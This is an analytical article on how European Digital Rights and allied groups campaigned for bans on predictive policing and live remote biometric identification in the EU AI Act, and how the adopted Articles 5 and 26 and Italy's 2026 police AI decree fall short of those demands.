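# European Digital Rights (EDRi) on predictive policing and police use of AI in the EU AI Act

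## EDRi, its allies and the making of the AI Act

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of more than fifty non-governmental organisations that work on privacy, surveillance and other online rights issues. From 2020 it campaigned for strict limits on police use of artificial intelligence, mainly by trying to shape the AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024. EDRi wanted the Act to ban predictive policing, the use of data to estimate who may commit a crime or where one may happen. It also wanted a ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places. RBI systems identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Finally, EDRi wanted police forces to list the AI they use in a public register. The Act partly meets each demand, with exceptions for law enforcement that member states' governments fought for.

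### The campaigners

The members listed in EDRi's *Our Network* include Access Now, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. Amnesty International has observer status. Two staff members, Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska, ran most of EDRi's work on police AI. Chander led on the AI Act and Jakubowska on biometrics, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. Chander came from anti-racist organising, which may help explain why EDRi's statements on policing focus on racial discrimination as much as on privacy.

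EDRi's closest partner on predictive policing was Fair Trials, a criminal justice watchdog. The human rights lawyer Stephen Jakobi founded it as Fair Trials Abroad in 1992, after several high-profile cases of injustice. Fair Trials' *About Us* gives Europe as the organisation's current focus. Fair Trials brought to the alliance a concern with criminal procedure, above all the presumption of innocence.

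EDRi was already campaigning on face recognition. It led Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that started in November 2020 and sought a legal ban on "biometric mass surveillance". EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) defines this as the blanket capture of everyone's biometric data in places such as parks, stations and shops, so the campaign targeted companies as well as the police. In February 2021 the coalition opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the European Commission, the EU's executive. A million signatures from at least seven countries would have obliged the Commission to respond.

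The petition closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures. In *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), Reclaim Your Face points out that only six of the ninety initiatives ever started had reached a million, and that all six used targeted social media advertising, which it refused to do on principle. It also claims a good deal of political influence. The Commission's draft law of April 2021 contained a partial ban, and in October 2021 the European Parliament passed a non-binding report calling for a full one. The timing fits this claim, but the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, had also called for a ban in June 2021, and legislators had reason to listen to them regardless of how many people signed the petition.

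### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act regulates AI by risk. Article 5 bans the riskiest uses outright, as prohibited practices. High-risk systems are legal but carry duties such as documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and the Commission's proposal left minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, alone, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Most of the dispute over police AI was about whether a given use should be prohibited or classed as high-risk.

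The duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. For example, a provider may be a company that sells face recognition software to a police force, the deployer. In general, providers must register a high-risk system in an EU database and describe its purpose and how it works. Deployers that are public authorities must register their use of the system and include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out how the system may affect people's rights. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), an analysis written by EDRi and allied groups, credits the coalition with winning the deployers' duty to register and the impact assessments. Police, migration and border authorities have lighter duties and a section of the database that the public cannot see.

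### The Commission's draft and the Parliament's answer

An EU law like the AI Act starts with a Commission proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, each adopt a position on it and then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It classed all remote biometric identification as high-risk and banned the police from using it live in public places, subject to exceptions. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who presented the draft, justified the ban on the grounds that many people are tracked at the same time. According to The Portugal News (2021), she added that the ordinary high-risk rules might not be enough when police do this in real time.

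EDRi called the draft "a small but significant step". In *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), it objected that the ban left out companies and public authorities other than the police, that governments could open a substantial list of exceptions through national law, and that identification from recorded footage stayed legal. In November 2021 a wider coalition of 123 organisations made nine recommendations for the whole Act.

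The Commission's bans did not include predictive policing, and on 1 March 2022 Fair Trials and EDRi published a joint statement asking the Council, the Parliament and every member government to add it to Article 5. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI* reproduces the statement with 45 signatories. Other pages give different totals because groups joined later. Fair Trials' *AI Act* lists the same 45 and seven more, among them Amnesty Tech and La Quadrature du Net. Besides digital rights groups, the signatories included the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe and the European Criminal Bar Association, whose members deal with police evidence in their work.

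Seven weeks later the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, published a draft report that added a ban on predictive policing to the text. The ban covered person-based prediction, which the draft described as "individualised risk assessments" of whether someone will offend or reoffend. Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* quotes their reason, that the practice "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence". The coalition had made a very similar argument, and Fair Trials presented the ban as following its call.

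The campaigners still wanted more. In *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now objected that forecasts about places and groups remained legal and that the exceptions for live face recognition were so broad that the "prohibition" practically gave the technology a legal basis. EDRi was more hopeful about biometrics. Benifei and many of the members negotiating for other political groups had publicly backed a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places, and in May 2022 Tudorache said that he would table amendments for a more comprehensive ban.

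The Parliament adopted that stronger position as its negotiating mandate on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In its press release, it announced a "full ban" on AI for biometric surveillance and predictive policing. The support was less solid than the totals suggest. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* describes a last-minute attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to let police use real-time biometric tracking. The attempt failed, but it showed that the governments had sympathisers inside the Parliament when the trilogues began that evening.

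### What the governments wanted

The Council had taken the opposite approach in its own position six months earlier. In its press release of 6 December 2022, the Council of the EU (2022) justified its changes for police by citing the "specificities of law enforcement authorities" and the need to keep "sensitive operational data" confidential. It said it had clarified the purposes for which live RBI is strictly necessary and therefore exceptionally allowed. It also explicitly excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act. The reasons given for the police changes are understandable, since a police force that publishes exactly how it searches for suspects may help the suspects, but they are very general. The press release gives no example of an investigation that disclosure would have harmed, or of a crime that a ban would have left unsolved.

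Interior ministries were organising at the same time. According to a paper for the Council's internal security committee, the presidency (the member state then chairing the Council) told governments in February 2023 to consolidate their internal security positions and bring them into other working groups before the trilogues.

A fuller record of what individual governments said came out only in January 2025. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, the journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and spoke to people who had attended the negotiations. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the committee that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland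 and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting.

Other governments also opposed particular restrictions. In October 2023 the ambassador of Spain, which then held the Council presidency, called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban the following month. In late November France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live face recognition. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. France also made an economic argument, warning on 15 November that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

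The French campaign was less hidden than the investigation suggests, because the Council had publicly announced the national security exclusion in December 2022. Maggiore and colleagues add details of who pushed for it and how hard. They also show that governments did not get everything they wanted, since several had sought to add dozens more crimes to the final list of sixteen.

Their claim that governments would gain the power to track citizens "in a matter of days" is harder to accept. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, objected that an exception to a ban does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Irina Orssich of the Commission's AI Office said in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* that member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act's but not looser ones. Ekker seems right about the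 law, but it is less clear how much this helps someone the police have already misidentified. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told the same journalists that oversight mostly begins after the violation.

### The final talks

In September 2023, with the trilogues about to reach the bans, EDRi coordinated another statement, which 115 organisations and individuals signed. They asked for legal limits on police, migration and national security uses of AI, for these authorities to register high-risk systems like everyone else, and for no blanket exemption for national security. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* includes the statement's annex, which works as a negotiating brief, going through the rival texts article by article and naming the Parliament's provisions that the coalition backed and the Council's exemptions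 that it rejected. In places the coalition asked for more than the Parliament had. The Parliament's text banned emotion recognition only in certain sectors, for instance, and the coalition wanted a general ban.

By late November the talks had stalled, in part over law enforcement and national security. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a civil society letter of 28 November, warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" the practices in question. The last trilogue opened on 6 December. Two days later, while negotiations continued, 70 organisations, including EDRi, and 34 individuals sent a further appeal. The individuals included Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and the researcher Joy Buolamwini.

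This letter, Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), accuses member states of "extremist demands" for police to be able to discriminate by race, religion and political views, but the governments' papers differ from that description. France had written on 24 November that police must be able to search for a person displaying a religious belief or political opinion, for example by a badge, when that person is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk. Denmark's ambassador said on 29 November that a ban should apply only where there is a risk of discrimination. The March 2022 signatories had in effect already answered Denmark by arguing that discrimination is so deep in police data that every predictive system will reproduce it. If that is true, Denmark's condition is always met and a total ban follows, but if it is true only of some systems,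 the case for regulating them one by one is much stronger. The December letter gives no argument that every system reproduces discrimination, and no evidence for its further claim that these tools do not keep people safe.

An official who took part told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks, when everyone was exhausted. The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. eucrim's *AI Act* attributes the exceptions for police to a wish to preserve their "operational capabilities" and the confidentiality of sensitive data. The Council had given the same reasons a year earlier.

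The ambassadors approved the agreement on 2 February 2024 and the Parliament adopted it on 13 March. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date.

In the joint analysis published on Amnesty International's site on 3 April 2024, EDRi and its partners saw the partial bans on predictive policing and live face recognition as an important sign that the EU was willing to draw red lines. But they thought the loopholes were so large that the bans might instead signal that some forms of mass surveillance and discrimination are legitimate.

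## Predictive policing: the ban EDRi wanted and the ban adopted

Predictive policing tools forecast the behaviour of people or groups, or crime in particular places. Person-based tools predict, for example, whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Group-based forecasts start from a profile, such as that of a typical gang member, which analysts build from data on past offenders. Place-based tools estimate where and when crime is likely, and police use them mainly to plan patrols. One such tool, Precobs, forecasts burglaries, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Bias in algorithms* (2022) lists it among the most widespread systems in Austria, Germany and Switzerland.

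EDRi and Fair Trials wanted all of these banned. Their March 2022 statement covers predictions about "individuals, groups and areas or locations". The annex to EDRi's September 2023 statement has the same list and calls for a ban on "all forms" of predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice. Both documents are on Statewatch's site.

The Act bans only some person-based prediction. Griff Ferris, Fair Trials' legal officer, called this "a small victory" in *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, the organisation's response to the December 2023 deal. Fair Trials mainly objected that the ban left out geographic systems, which police forces across Europe use widely.

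### Article 5(1)(d), phrase by phrase

Article 5(1)(d) bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that estimates the risk of a "natural person" committing a criminal offence, where the estimate is "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" that have a direct link to criminal activity.

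In February 2025, the European Commission explained its reading of these phrases in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

**A natural person's risk of offending.** The ban covers forecasts at any stage, from crime prevention to decisions on parole. It does not cover forecasts about companies or, in principle, about places. However, if a system uses a neighbourhood's risk score to help profile someone who lives there, the Commission treats it as person-based. The offence must also be criminal, so the ban does not cover tools that predict petty traffic offences or irregularities in tax returns. EDRi had asked for more in January 2025, when it signed *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*,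 a letter from the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition that calls for the guidelines to include predictions with administrative consequences.

**"Based solely on".** Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, as in the EU's general data protection law. It includes applying a group profile to an individual. The Act's examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. A system that also uses other information may escape the ban, but the Commission wants that information to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force cannot legalise a tool by adding one token variable. What would be enough is less clear because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, the guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment.

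The exception for human assessment usually applies when police already have a reasonable suspicion about someone. The guidelines also apply it to a judge who is deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial, with help from a tool that considers age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The facts in this example concern the alleged crime, but the prediction concerns a crime the person might commit next. So once facts link someone to one offence, the authorities may use much of the personal information that the ban otherwise stops them from relying on. The ban therefore gives little protection to people who have already had contact with the police, who are the people EDRi worries about most.

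Person-based tools that police may still use are generally classified as high-risk. This classification changes little for now, because the AI Omnibus has postponed the duties that come with it.

### Four test cases

EDRi wanted to ban maps of burglary hot spots, but the AI Act neither bans them nor classes them as high-risk. *Law Enforcement*, a help page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, puts such maps outside the high-risk category as long as they do not link the forecast to identifiable people. Its examples seem to come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) and may still change. The maps are an exception to the Future of Privacy Forum's statement that a system which escapes the ban will be high-risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that the EU's data protection directive for police may not apply to them, since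 they usually work with aggregated statistics.

The second case is a risk score that an officer reviews before acting on it. If the score is based only on things like age, address and nationality, the review should not make it legal, because the officer's assessment must already rest on facts about a crime. The Commission is less strict in one example. It allows a system that flags dangerous behaviour in a crowd as a sign that someone is about to commit a crime, if a human then checks the result. The human assessment comes after the system's, although the system does judge what the person is doing. A reviewed score is high-risk if the person is already in custody. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of police scoring detained young suspects for their likelihood of reoffending, with officials making the final decision. EDRi would have banned the score in all these cases.

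The adopted ban probably prohibits police lists of likely young offenders. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers it "likely" that the ban covers a police tool that scores children partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, after which police register and monitor them. The example appears to be a response to the coalition's letter, which requested coverage of ProKid, a Dutch system that predicted whether children would end up in police records. But the high-risk category includes tools that assess "past criminal behaviour", so a force could probably make its list legal by restricting it to children with convictions and scoring them on their offences, whereas EDRi's ban would have covered that list too.

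Finally, a tool that ranks suspects whom evidence already ties to a crime is legal but high-risk. In the guidelines' example, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups, and an AI system then combines crime maps with data on the movements of their cars. The AI Act Service Desk stretches the category further. When a child goes missing, it would let police use a system that searches for suspects among registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood, based on their movements and past victims, even though nothing links any of them to the disappearance before the search starts. EDRi would probably have banned both tools, since its statements cover profiling as well as prediction.

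### EDRi's argument for a total ban

The two joint statements make roughly this argument. Police records reflect past discrimination, and every system that learns from them will repeat it. Acting on a forecast undermines the presumption of innocence, and secrecy prevents people from challenging the results. Safeguards therefore cannot make these systems acceptable, and the law should ban them.

Some evidence supports the claim about police records. In a 2019 survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 22% of people in the EU who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority said that police had stopped them in the previous twelve months, compared with 13% of others. This does not prove discrimination, since age or place of residence may explain part of the gap. A better objection is that many records come from victims. Police prejudice has much less influence on a database of reported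 burglaries than on one of stops or drug arrests. EDRi could reply that victims' reports are uneven as well, because people who distrust the police are less likely to call them. That seems right, but the bias may then have the opposite effect and leave a poor district with too few police.

EDRi's claim that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes" is much stronger, and a single counterexample would refute it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights treats this as a question for testing, and recommends assessing such algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards. EDRi's best reply is that outsiders usually cannot run the tests because most of the models are proprietary, so although some systems may be fair, they often can't tell which ones. This argument is easier to defend than the claim about all systems, but it supports requiring police to prove that a tool is fair before they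 use it, rather than a permanent ban.

The 2022 statement invokes the presumption of innocence, objecting that these systems lead to punishment before people "have carried out the alleged act". But preventing crime has always involved judging risk. Judges did this in bail hearings long before they had software, and parole decisions also require a forecast. The presumption of innocence also mainly protects people facing charges, and the EU directive on it applies only once a person is suspected or accused of a crime.

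EDRi has a good reply to the legal point. The European Commission accepts that the AI Act extends the presumption of innocence to the stage before any investigation opens, and the Act's reasoning is that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. EU lawmakers therefore accepted EDRi's principle, at least for pure profiling. It is hard to see how the principle could apply to a burglary map, which identifies no suspect, so EDRi's case against place-based prediction has to rely on discrimination and secrecy.

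The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that the public knows very little about predictive policing algorithms, their training data or what police do with the predictions, because of trade secrets, data privacy and police confidentiality. But some tools use logistic regression, a standard statistical method that a specialist can inspect, and a law could force police to disclose how the others work. Secrecy is therefore mainly a reason to require disclosure, and a reason for a ban only if governments refuse to require it. The Act does let police keep their entries in the EU database from the public.

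Existing law also gives weak protection to people in heavily policed areas. If a map leads police to patrol districts where most residents belong to ethnic minorities, this may be indirect discrimination. The Agency notes that indirect discrimination is harder to prove than direct discrimination, and that police can justify it by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

### How a feedback loop works

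The claim that these systems repeat past discrimination depends largely on feedback loops, in which a system's predictions influence the data later used to update it. If a tool sends more patrols to a district, the patrols will record more crime there, and those records may reinforce the tool's prediction.

In an invented example, districts A and B each have 100 offences a year. The police send 60% of their patrols to A and 40% to B, and they learn of offences only through patrols, so they record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. If a tool then allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A gets 60% of them again. This repeats every year, and nothing in the records shows that the two districts have the same amount of crime. If the tool instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, A gets all of them. The police then record no crime in B, so B never gets a patrol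 again. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights calls this kind of feedback "runaway".

Proportional allocation also exaggerates real differences. Suppose B has 110 offences and A still has 100. The ratio of A's patrols to B's starts at 1.5 and is divided by 1.1 each year, so B overtakes A after five years. After 25 years B has about 88% of the patrols, although it has only 10% more offences than A.

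Reports from victims can break the loop. Suppose that each district again has 100 offences, that victims report 50 of them in each, and that patrols find another 50 in total, split in the same proportion as the patrols. The police record 80 offences in A and 70 in B. A's share of patrols falls from 60% to 53%, then to 51%, and the skew soon disappears. This is a counterexample, at least in theory, to EDRi's claim about all systems, but it depends on victims in both districts reporting equally often. If victims in B report only 30 offences, A's share settles at 62.5%.

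The Agency tested these factors together in its own simulation of a simplified policing algorithm. It varied how often victims report crime, how the police distribute patrols, how easily they detect offences and how much crime each neighbourhood really has. Some of the values came from crime surveys, and the model ran through many rounds of prediction and updating. The main lesson, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *FRA Report on artificial intelligence and discrimination*, is that police who go to one area because of biased records will mainly detect crime there.

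The simulation shows how a loop can form and under what conditions, but not how often this happens. The Agency stresses that it did not study real systems, and that in practice people usually have a say in where patrols go. It also noticed a gap in the draft AI Act, which required high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment to deal with biased feedback loops, but did not class place-based tools as high-risk. On the Commission's current reading they are still not high-risk, even though patrol maps are the standard example of the problem.

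### Evidence from tools in use

The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged this risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and created a risk of discrimination. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

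If that error rate held for every use, OxRec misjudged around 11,000 cases a year. This is alarming, but knowing whether the tool made things worse would require the error rate of probation officers working without it. Oversight eventually caught the problem, as supporters of regulation would hope, but only after the service had applied the tool to a great many people. The Act's ban would not have prevented this, because OxRec assesses people with a proven offence. The European Commission cites a validation study of OxRec in its guidelines when describing the benefits of crime prediction.

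The campaign group Statewatch reported five months after the ban took effect that authorities across Europe still use data to predict where crime may occur and to profile people as criminals (*Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'*, 2025). eucrim's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* summarises the report's findings as racial and socio-economic profiling, unjust outcomes and deliberate secrecy. Wahl (*Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects*, 2025) describes a similar report on Belgium by Statewatch and two Belgian human rights leagues.

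These organisations want a ban and chose cases that support one, so their reports are better evidence that the tools exist than of how a typical one performs. The Act allows so much that continued use of the tools does not show police are breaking it. Whether a person-based tool breaks the Act depends on what data it uses and what police knew about each person beforehand.

These documents contain even less on whether the tools reduce crime. The joint statements give no figures, and neither does the guidelines' chapter on crime prediction, though it mentions efficiency and the needs of forces with scarce resources. This is a problem for both sides, because a government needs evidence of a benefit to justify the risk of discrimination, and EDRi's case for a total ban would be much stronger if it could show that the benefit is small.

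About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions. It dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, whereas the European Commission's first yearly review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gives 2 August 2026. Most of the member states consulted for the review saw no need to change the list of bans, but they gave their views in May 2025, when the bans were three months old and there was almost no experience to draw on. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed further prohibitions. The Commission listed several practices to monitor, including emotion recognition and AI-assisted scams, but not predictive policing.

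## Face recognition in public places: the exceptions for police

EDRi wanted complete bans on both predictive policing and face recognition, but got partial ones. It had asked the EU to prohibit all remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places, whether live or from recordings, by police, other authorities and companies. The AI Act bans only live use for law enforcement, and each member state can allow up to three exceptions by passing a law.

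### What the ban covers

The ban covers a system only if it carries out remote biometric identification (RBI) in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum takes these four conditions from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. A system that carries out RBI but does not meet all the other conditions is generally classed as high-risk instead.

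The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. They limit RBI to systems that work without a person's active involvement. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only checks whether the person holding it is its owner. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding one. A system with a longer delay is post RBI, even if it uses the same camera.

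Publicly accessible spaces include privately owned places and places that charge for entry, such as shops and stadiums. They do not include borders or migration detention centres, an exclusion that EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) strongly opposes.

The AI Act's ban covers only law enforcement use, so it does not apply to a supermarket that uses face recognition to look for shoplifters on its own behalf. EDRi argues that the EU's general data protection law already bans this, citing a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act. But the recital only records that national data protection authorities have prohibited such use in individual decisions, which are weaker than a general ban.

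### The exceptions and the procedure

Article 5(1)(h) allows live RBI where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing persons or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify someone suspected of one of sixteen listed kinds of crime, from terrorism and murder to sabotage and environmental crime.

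For suspects, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. A listed offence punishable by six months to five years would therefore qualify. EDRi's phrase "minimum 4-year sentence" suggests a narrower exception than the law contains. Because national criminal codes set the penalties, the same act may justify live face recognition in one country but not in another.

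Before police can use an exception, several things have to happen:

1. The member state passes a national authorising law, which specifies the purposes and crimes it covers, and notifies the Commission within 30 days of adopting it.
2. The police force completes a fundamental rights impact assessment and registers the system in the EU database.
3. For each use, police send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. That body may approve only what is necessary and proportionate, with limits on the time, the area and the people concerned.
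4. Police use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. Under the guidelines, two trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.
5. Police notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and the data protection authority. Both send yearly reports to the Commission.

In urgent cases, police may start using the system before they have registered it or obtained authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The law's urgency clauses mention only registration and authorisation, so they do not allow police to delay the impact assessment, although EDRi believes they do.

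The word "confirm" in the fourth step may matter in court. EDRi and the legal scholar Douwe Korff take it to mean that police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out speculative searches. That reading seems right for a scan of a crowd just to see who is there. It is more doubtful when police have a suspect's face but not their name, because the third exception expressly covers "identification". The guidelines also relax the single-target rule for terrorist threats, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

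### Lighter rules for recordings

Article 26(10) sets no list of crimes and no minimum penalty for post RBI, so police could use it to investigate a shop theft. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching for a suspected or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it, but a court must be able to review the decision. The authority does not have to be independent, although it does for live RBI. EDRi complains about live RBI that police bodies in some countries may end up "marking their own homework", but the complaint applies better to post RBI.

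Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This probably covers the most common case, in which a camera has filmed an unknown person committing a crime.

Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Police must also document each use in the case file. But the AI Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. EDRi wrote in 2024 that post remote biometric identification, which searches recordings, was "de-facto banned" until member states updated their laws. Article 26(10) contains no such condition, so until the duties start, data protection law and national law set the limits on these searches.

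### EDRi's objections

EDRi argues that live remote biometric identification (RBI) treats everyone as guilty until proven innocent and can never be proportionate, because a camera cannot find one face in a crowd without scanning the others. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reasoned similarly in 2021 when it blocked a police system called Sari Real Time. Biometric Update reports that the system would have deleted the images of non-suspects immediately, but the Garante objected that it would still scan everyone indiscriminately.

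Governments reply that police are searching for specific people, even though the cameras scan everyone. A paper defending Italy's 2026 decree on police AI, published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of parliament, argues that judicial authorisation and time limits rule out general surveillance of the population. Using one camera for an afternoon could be compared to posting an officer in a station with a photograph, since the officer also looks at every passer-by. The comparison does not hold for thousands of cameras, because no force could post an officer at each of them. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a "feeling of constant surveillance" can deter people from assembling, so much of the disagreement is about whether authorised uses will stay rare.

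The number of false matches also grows with the number of people police look for at once. Suppose 50,000 people pass through a station in a day, and the system wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. If police are looking for one person, they can expect a false alert about every 20 days. With a watch list of 1,000 people, the system makes 50 million comparisons and produces about 50 false alerts a day. If five people on the list walk past and the system recognises them all, 50 of the 55 alerts are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only one passer-by in a thousand.

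The Act's single-target rule therefore greatly reduces the risk of wrongful stops, but it doesn't address EDRi's objection, because the cameras still scan all 50,000 people. The example may also explain why EDRi reports that live face recognition trials in London were accurate only about 19% of the time. If 19% is the share of alerts that were correct, the software could still be one that rarely confuses two faces.

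EDRi also thinks that identifying people later from recordings is no less intrusive than identifying them live. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan calls the distinction between live and post RBI arbitrary and warns that police could use recordings to identify protesters without suspecting a crime. Article 26(10) would forbid such a search, because it requires a link to an offence or one of the other listed grounds. But if someone at the protest broke a window, that could provide the link, and police might then argue that they need to identify everyone who stood nearby.

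The best reason for treating live RBI more strictly is that a live match can send officers after someone within minutes, whereas a match from a recording leaves time for checks and for a judge. This is a good reason to worry more about errors in live use, but it does not show that recordings threaten privacy less. EDRi seems to be right about privacy, because police with weeks of footage from many cameras can work out whom someone met and which meetings they attended, and people walking past a camera cannot know whether this will happen later.

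In EDRi's view, the exceptions also risk legitimising a practice that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed. The Italian interior ministry said that a face recognition system went live at Rome's Olimpico stadium in August 2016. But according to IrpiMedia, the Garante had approved it only for police to compare footage of any clashes with pictures of spectators taken at the entrances. This use is closer to post RBI, so the stadium is not a clear counterexample to EDRi's claim.

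Supporters of the Act can answer that it authorises nothing by itself. A country that passes no law keeps the whole ban, and Article 5(8) leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact. EDRi concedes that the earlier data protection rules for police did not expressly prohibit using biometric data, and that the Act makes it clearer that live RBI without an authorising law is illegal. The Act therefore only narrows what states may legally do. But EDRi has a point about the politics, because an interior minister can now present a face recognition law as implementing EU rules.

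### From Brussels to the member states

Because member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act's, EDRi advised activists in 2024 to take the campaign to national governments and parliaments. Its first choice was a national ban on all RBI, live and post, by anyone. It considered Germany and Austria the most promising countries for a ban, since they had been the most vocal about live RBI in the negotiations and Austria had formally called the exceptions "too far-reaching". Where a ban lacked support, EDRi suggested blocking any law that would authorise RBI. This is simpler, but a later government could easily reverse it.

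If a government insists on an authorising law, EDRi wants it to be as narrow as possible. Its guide proposes allowing only one or two of the exceptions, raising the sentence threshold to six years, and dropping crimes such as sabotage and drug trafficking, where EDRi considers catching the culprit less urgent. The guide also proposes removing the urgency clauses and letting only judges authorise a search.

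The last resort is complaints and lawsuits. Activists could complain, for example, if police scan passers-by against a whole database of missing people, or fit street cameras with face recognition in case a threat arises. The plan makes good use of the Act's wording, but EDRi admits that up to twenty-seven national laws may be much harder to fight than a single European law. Enforcement is also "highly scattered", according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and different authorities in the same country are sometimes responsible for different bans.

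### Italy's decree

On 10 June 2026 the Italian government approved a draft decree on police use of AI. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said police would use biometric data only in "exceptional" cases, such as a terrorist threat or the search for a missing person or fugitive. "This won't be a Big Brother," he added, according to The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026).

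Critics remained concerned. Padella (2026) wrote in *AI Act all'italiana* that the draft's most sensitive points included its rules on live RBI and the creation of face databases of everyone who attends a public event. One submission to the Camera dei deputati called for parliament to delete all of Article 8, on live RBI. Another paper published by the Camera dei deputati noted that courts can decline to apply national rules that conflict with directly effective EU law, and can refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

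The Commission intervened at the end of July. Its spokesperson called the ban on live RBI clear, "barring strictly limited exceptions", and said it did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements, Eunews (2026) reported. On 30 July the European affairs committee of the lower house postponed its vote on the decree. Il Sole 24 Ore, a business daily, attributes the delay to an objection from Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, while Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) cites criticism from the opposition. *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026) calls the Commission's criticism paradoxical, because the Omnibus had weakened the AI Act only days earlier.

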